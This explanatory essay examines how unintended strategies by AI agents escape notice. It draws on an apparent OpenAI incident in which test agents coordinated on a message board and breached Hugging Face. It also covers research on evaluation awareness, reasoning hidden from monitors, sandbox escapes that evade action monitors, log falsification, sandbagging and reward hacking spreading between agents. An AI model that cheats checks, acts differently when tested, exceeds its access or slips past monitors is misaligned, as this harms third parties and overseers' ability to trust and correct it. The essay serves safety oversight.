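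These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 made up only 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Designers who know that a task is impossible can treat a pass as proof of cheating, as with ImpossibleBench, and be suspicious of very long attempts. If they don't know the task is impossible, an agent that keeps trying looks admirably persistent to them. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work.

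OpenAI could have used results it already had to list the 198 tasks before the tests began, then watched the agents assigned to them more closely. It would not have needed to foresee what those agents would do.

OpenAI later found warning signs in the earlier training too, when it used language models to review what its agents had written while reasoning through their tasks. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly the same, so a designer tracking only the total would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data.

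### The size of the record

Even a small sign can be hard to follow up when agents produce far more text than people can read. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long.

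The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in that time. If the average transcript had only one million tokens, or perhaps 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each one and about 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". While preparing one early chart, an agent overlooked a large amount of data, which the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often difficult to understand and did not always emphasise the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but often had to rely on the agents' unverified reports.

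The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. METR found that the readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a reader failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. The investigators did not catch any of the readers lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The investigators also said that they could not have done an investigation like this in the time available without AI help.

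Tools such as Hodoscope could reduce the amount of reading, but someone would have to run them during the tests. The staff who made decisions in May and June had only a few observations from a much larger set of events, not METR's reconstruction, so pausing the run while they found out more would have been useful.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published with the technical report, describes a new rule for the company's most severe alerts. These alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also working on a system to stop tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

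In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would stop unless they could show that the alert was false. Someone who has found a strange behaviour and doesn't understand it would previously have had a weak case for stopping a test, but now has a good one. Applied to the earlier warnings, the rule might have changed the following:

| Warning | Timing relative to July 11, when the breach began | What OpenAI did | What the rule might have changed |
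|---|---|---|---|
| Team sees messages and internet access | About 46 days before | Has not disclosed any response | Probably nothing, because no alert paged anyone |
| Alert of June 27 | 14 days before | Investigated and let the run continue | A pause, if the alert had counted as severe |
| Alert of July 5 | 6 days before | Took the service offline and resumed tests on July 7 | Little, because the rule doesn't say when a test may restart |
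| Alert of July 19 | 8 days after | Began stopping runs after about five and a half hours | A pause about five hours sooner |

Whether a rule for severe alerts would have covered the June case depends on how OpenAI would have classified the alert. It began as unusual network activity, and people found the more serious facts only when they investigated. Such a rule works best if responders can raise an alert's severity as they learn more.

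OpenAI plans other changes that would help in cases like the May sighting and the July restart. It is writing a protocol for reporting misaligned behaviour, whether a monitor or an employee notices it. The protocol will list the signs that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and the teams that must take part. It will also specify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it.

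Even a decision to pause may not take full effect immediately. After the July discovery, OpenAI did not completely block new ExploitGym runs until July 20. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, but then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. The company is now building tools to stop every run of a given test or type of agent at once.

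### What newer monitoring would have caught

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, mainly when agents were writing code inside the company and during many of its training runs. The monitors did not run on the tests that led to the breach. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated the research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was therefore monitoring least closely where it had low expectations, which made it less likely that anyone would notice a surprising ability in the model.

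OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough for the 30-minute rule to prevent the breach, if staff could have stopped the runs promptly.

The estimate is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after the event, when it had already used what it learned from the investigation to improve how well its monitors detect these kinds of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate is partly a test on a case the system was built to catch. It doesn't show how well the system would detect a different strategy, and OpenAI did not say how many false alerts the system would have raised over the same period.

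The monitors also depend on agents writing down their plans. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

An extra day's notice would have been valuable, but staff had already received one warning two weeks before the breach and another about a month before that. If they had responded to another alert as they did in June, they might again have decided to carry on. Both the monitoring and the rule are therefore necessary, because a page has little value if staff can acknowledge it and let the run continue.

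OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some of the early warnings "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its post says that they "should" have. Hindsight bias is a reason to make some allowance for the staff, who could not have known that agents would attack Hugging Face. But responders had established on June 27 that agents were communicating when they were meant to be isolated.

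### What false alerts would cost

If most severe alerts are false, the new rule will often interrupt harmless work. The amount of disruption depends on how many alerts there are and how quickly staff can clear them.

In a hypothetical month, staff receive 100 severe alerts, and only one is genuine. They clear 80 of the 99 false alerts within half an hour each. They pause for four hours on each of the other 19 and on the genuine one. The unnecessary pauses total 76 hours, and the first half-hour of investigation for each alert adds at most 50 more. The pauses are worthwhile if the pause for the genuine alert prevents more harm than the 19 unnecessary ones cause.

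The consequences of the breach suggest that this would be worthwhile. The Next Web reported that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks on models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Two weeks is 336 hours, more than the wasted pauses in the example would add up to in four months. Each of those pauses would also affect only one activity, whereas the response to the breach held up much of the company's research. This comparison doesn't count the harm to Hugging Face.

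Published figures on real alerts are limited. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, so a rule for the most severe alerts would have added almost no work.

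Tests of hacking ability would probably set off many more alerts than ordinary coding does, because agents in them are supposed to do things that look dangerous. OpenAI could reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold for a severe one, but an alert like the one in June might then fall below it. It could also give the monitor a list of what each test permits, so that attacking the assigned software raises no alert but contacting another agent does. That would help only with boundaries the designers had thought of in advance.

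According to The Next Web, the monitoring system OpenAI now requires for training its most capable models needs about 20% more computing power. OpenAI uses this extra computing power whether or not there are any alerts.

The greater danger of false alerts may be that they make staff less careful. Someone who has cleared 50 in a row may expect the next to be false too. The rule could make this worse, because a test can continue if staff judge an alert false but must stop if they can't decide. If tired staff wrongly cleared half of the genuine alerts, the rule would prevent only half as much harm, yet the number of pauses would barely change. To detect such mistakes, OpenAI could ask people outside the test team to re-examine a random sample of cleared alerts.

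Staff also need to be able to report what they notice when there has been no alert. On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues.

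The framework is voluntary, and the law may not require developers to report such incidents either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies to models that companies have placed on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. Other companies may therefore learn about a similar strategy only if the developer chooses to tell them or they find the agents in their own systems, as Hugging Face did.

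## Unintended strategies that surprise nobody

OpenAI's staff saw agents doing something odd before the Hugging Face breach, but other unintended strategies don't look odd to people. A system may behave as its designer intended throughout training, or do so only when it recognises a test. People may also have seen a fault so often that they expect it, or so many agents may share the fault that none stands out.

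### Identical behaviour in training

A system can learn the wrong goal even if its designers reward exactly the right behaviour. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, a red "expert" always visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed, even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

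"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting spheres in order but learned to follow a red agent instead. In goal misgeneralisation, unlike specification gaming, the reward is correct. Here, both goals led to the same behaviour in training. The paper reports a similar result in Gopher, a language model. Gopher was given ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which it had to ask the user for the missing values. When it was then given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?"

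Shah and colleagues then imagined two much more capable systems. One does what its designers intend. The other has an unwanted goal, but is clever enough to know that its designers will penalise it for acting against their wishes, so it behaves well during training. Because the two behave identically then, they receive the same reward, even if only intended behaviour is rewarded.

A long record of good behavior is strong evidence against careless deception but almost no evidence against careful deception. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 1% chance that a system is deceptive, then watches 10,000 good runs. If an honest system and a deceptive one would both be certain to produce those runs, the probability stays at 1%. If the deceptive one would slip once in 1,000 runs, the probability falls below one in a million. If it would slip once in a million runs, the probability barely changes.

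The second system was hypothetical in 2022. Later work has found some of its features in real models, but not the whole system. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI studied how its o3 model reasoned about graders and monitors that the task did not mention. During part of o3's reinforcement learning, which came before any safety training and used no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%.

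In the most relevant test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Late in the capabilities training, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about oversight in 54.9%. In the released version, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI could not yet tell which. A designer who saw only the 0.7% misbehavior rate would have been pleased and had no reason to investigate further.

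In another test, which checked whether the model would deliberately do badly, misbehaviour instead rose from 1.7% to 10.8% between the same two versions, so the later training did not produce a model that always looked good. OpenAI also reported very little successful reward hacking during the training it studied. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions another finding from joint work with OpenAI, that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning goes on. Such a model would behave well wherever the grader rewards good behaviour, which makes it hard to distinguish from one that follows its instructions.

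Shah and colleagues exposed their agent's goal by changing something that had stayed the same throughout training. This works well if the designer guesses which constant feature the system relies on. Thompson faced the same difficulty when he listed the conditions that might affect his circuit. Similarly, in the test of deliberate underperformance, OpenAI told the model in one version that a high score would block its deployment, and in another that a low score would. Over training, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the first version. Running just one version could not have shown that the incentive made the difference.

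Changing the conditions should work less well against a system that can recognise the change as a test. Such a system would reveal its unwanted goal only if it misjudged whether anyone could penalise it. Shah and colleagues suggested interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, as one alternative. Reading the model's written reasoning is easier but less reliable. OpenAI's researchers had to read a lot of o3's reasoning by hand before they noticed that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" had gradually come to refer to oversight.

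### Systems that recognise a test

A system can behave better in tests than in use just by detecting the test and responding to it, even if it has no secret long-term goal.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the American level within a few months.

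A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that this was true of 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a designer doesn't know whether to adjust the test results up or down.

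*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Some of the poor test results may therefore have come from models that had guessed the wrong purpose.

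By contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told that its task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. In a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, adding one line with this information cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. If the unlabelled runs are closer to ordinary use, a designer who ran only labelled tests would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

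These two results may not conflict, because peralice's line announced a test and also hinted at what it measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the objective was what mattered. The two results also came from different models.

How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable guide to how often it recognises a test. According to the trade site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less often.

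The second explanation has become more plausible as models have learned to do more without visible reasoning. AISI measured this ability with maths problems. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before managed only problems of about six minutes. A model with GPT-6 Astra's ability could presumably also work out that it is in a test, or plan a short piece of misbehaviour, without leaving anything for a monitor to read.

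Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, give a reason to expect this to continue. They found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and text prediction is a large part of what developers are trying to improve. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

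AISI also tested monitors that see only a model's actions. It had models try to leave simulated sandboxes, and in the least protected one, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). The model was running without its usual safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, so watching actions seems to remain useful against misbehaviour that takes many steps. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

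One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking real conversations from a recent model, removing identifying details, keeping the opening part and letting the new model continue. Because the openings are real, the new model sees much less that looks artificial. The method also covers ordinary situations that nobody would have thought to test. However, it only covers what people have already used a model for, and a more capable model may attract new uses. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI includes this kind of simulation among its regular methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and acknowledges that each falls short.

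Designers can also run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, as peralice did. The difference in how often the model uses the unintended strategy is informative even if neither run surprises anyone. But finding no difference is ambiguous, because a model that recognises the unlabelled version as a test too would behave the same way in both.

### Faults that people have come to expect

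In 2026, occasional cheating by AI agents doesn't surprise the people who test them. In peralice's benchmark of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, in about 30%. These rates depend heavily on the tasks. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating was in two of the environments, and it rarely cheated in nearly all the others.

When people expect a fault, they may record it and carry on. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a process like this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found O-ring damage in 1981, after the shuttle program's second flight.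 The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. Each time the damage recurred, the earlier decision made it easier to accept again, and the engineers came to consider this departure from the design normal.

Vaughan thought that the managers had followed procedures under which the fault had come to count as acceptable, not that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued for waiting for warmer weather, but they were arguing against years of documented decisions that the joint was safe enough. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, objected to officials taking comfort in the damaged seals. He wrote that the seals weren't supposed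 to erode at all and that "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong."

A developer that finds cheating in 30% of runs and releases the model without any disaster has some reason to be relaxed about 30% next time. Having a name for the behaviour may make it easier to relax, because "reward hacking" sounds like an explanation even when nobody has investigated the particular case. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI's responders let a test continue after tracing strange network activity to agents whose task was hacking.

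Testers may also dismiss bad behaviour with the familiar excuse that the model thought it was in a simulation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

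The comparison is weaker in other respects. A failed O-ring could destroy a shuttle, whereas an agent that cheats on a coding exercise usually wastes someone's time, so tolerating a known rate of cheating may be reasonable. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a good safety record is less reassuring than it was for the shuttle, because last year's harmless cheating came from a less capable system. Vaughan could reconstruct how engineers' judgements shifted because she had extensive records of their decisions. Showing the same shift at an AI company would require similar records, since published rates of cheating can't show how staff reacted to them.

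An unintended strategy can also escape notice because the model's behaviour looks familiar. peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, and at first assumed the grader was faulty because the model seemed so honest and its explanations sounded right. On closer reading, peralice found that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the differences mattered. Comparing the model's claims with its work revealed this, and anyone can make that comparison without being surprised first.

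Old records can also be checked. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which the search had missed. It dated from January, and staff found it in August only because they were collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

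A search on that scale doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is normal, but it can only find what the first scan passes on. Misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access would have been in the 98% that the scan screened out. The reviewer was also Claude, which may share blind spots with the models it was reading about.

Another way to counter familiarity is to bring in outsiders. Apollo Research announced a pilot in November in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. They should be less used to OpenAI's habits than its own employees are, but they study misbehaving models for a living, so they are presumably already used to a good deal of misbehavior.

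### Cheating that spreads between agents

A fault can also become normal among the agents themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade them to bypass the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete.

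In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submitted programs, with labels showing which ones the automatic check had accepted. Vaid usually planted the first cheat in this record. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for most of the work. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
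|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat, accepted but later reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Adding that sentence for agents working alone led 30 of 68 to cheat. Without it, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

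After seeing a single accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents did, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On Vaid's other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating seems to depend heavily on the task.

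These experiments are good evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because Vaid decided what each agent saw. Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that OpenAI's agents probably found their message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway, so it is unclear how much it changed their behavior.

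If 94% of a team cheats, the honest agents are the unusual ones. A tool such as Hodoscope would find nothing distinctive if every group cheated equally often, and a person who had read 50 runs would probably think cheating was the normal way to do the task. The simplest remedy is to compare the team against a reference it can't influence. The same model cheated 7% of the time when working alone, so running some agents in isolation would reveal the difference immediately. Testing agents only in isolation, as many evaluations do, would miss the problem.

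Checking the work independently is more direct. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. However, hidden tests can be faulty in ordinary work.

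Vaid also looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using a detector trained to recognise when the model had been given permission to cheat. Scores were scaled so that 0 matched an agent working alone and 1 matched an agent with explicit permission. Agents that saw an accepted cheat averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels averaged 0.35. This fits the idea that acceptance works as permission, but the margins of error overlap, and the detector could only detect something Vaid had already thought of.

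Finally, some agents may report the problem. According to the technology site tbreak, Google DeepMind researchers saw this in a group of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. In one run, the agents had solved 37 problems properly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic marker. The exploit spread through a shared library and helped to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the false proofs, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part, but they had no way to stop the cheating. An overseer could have learned about it from those complaints or from the group's sudden pace of one problem every 48 seconds.
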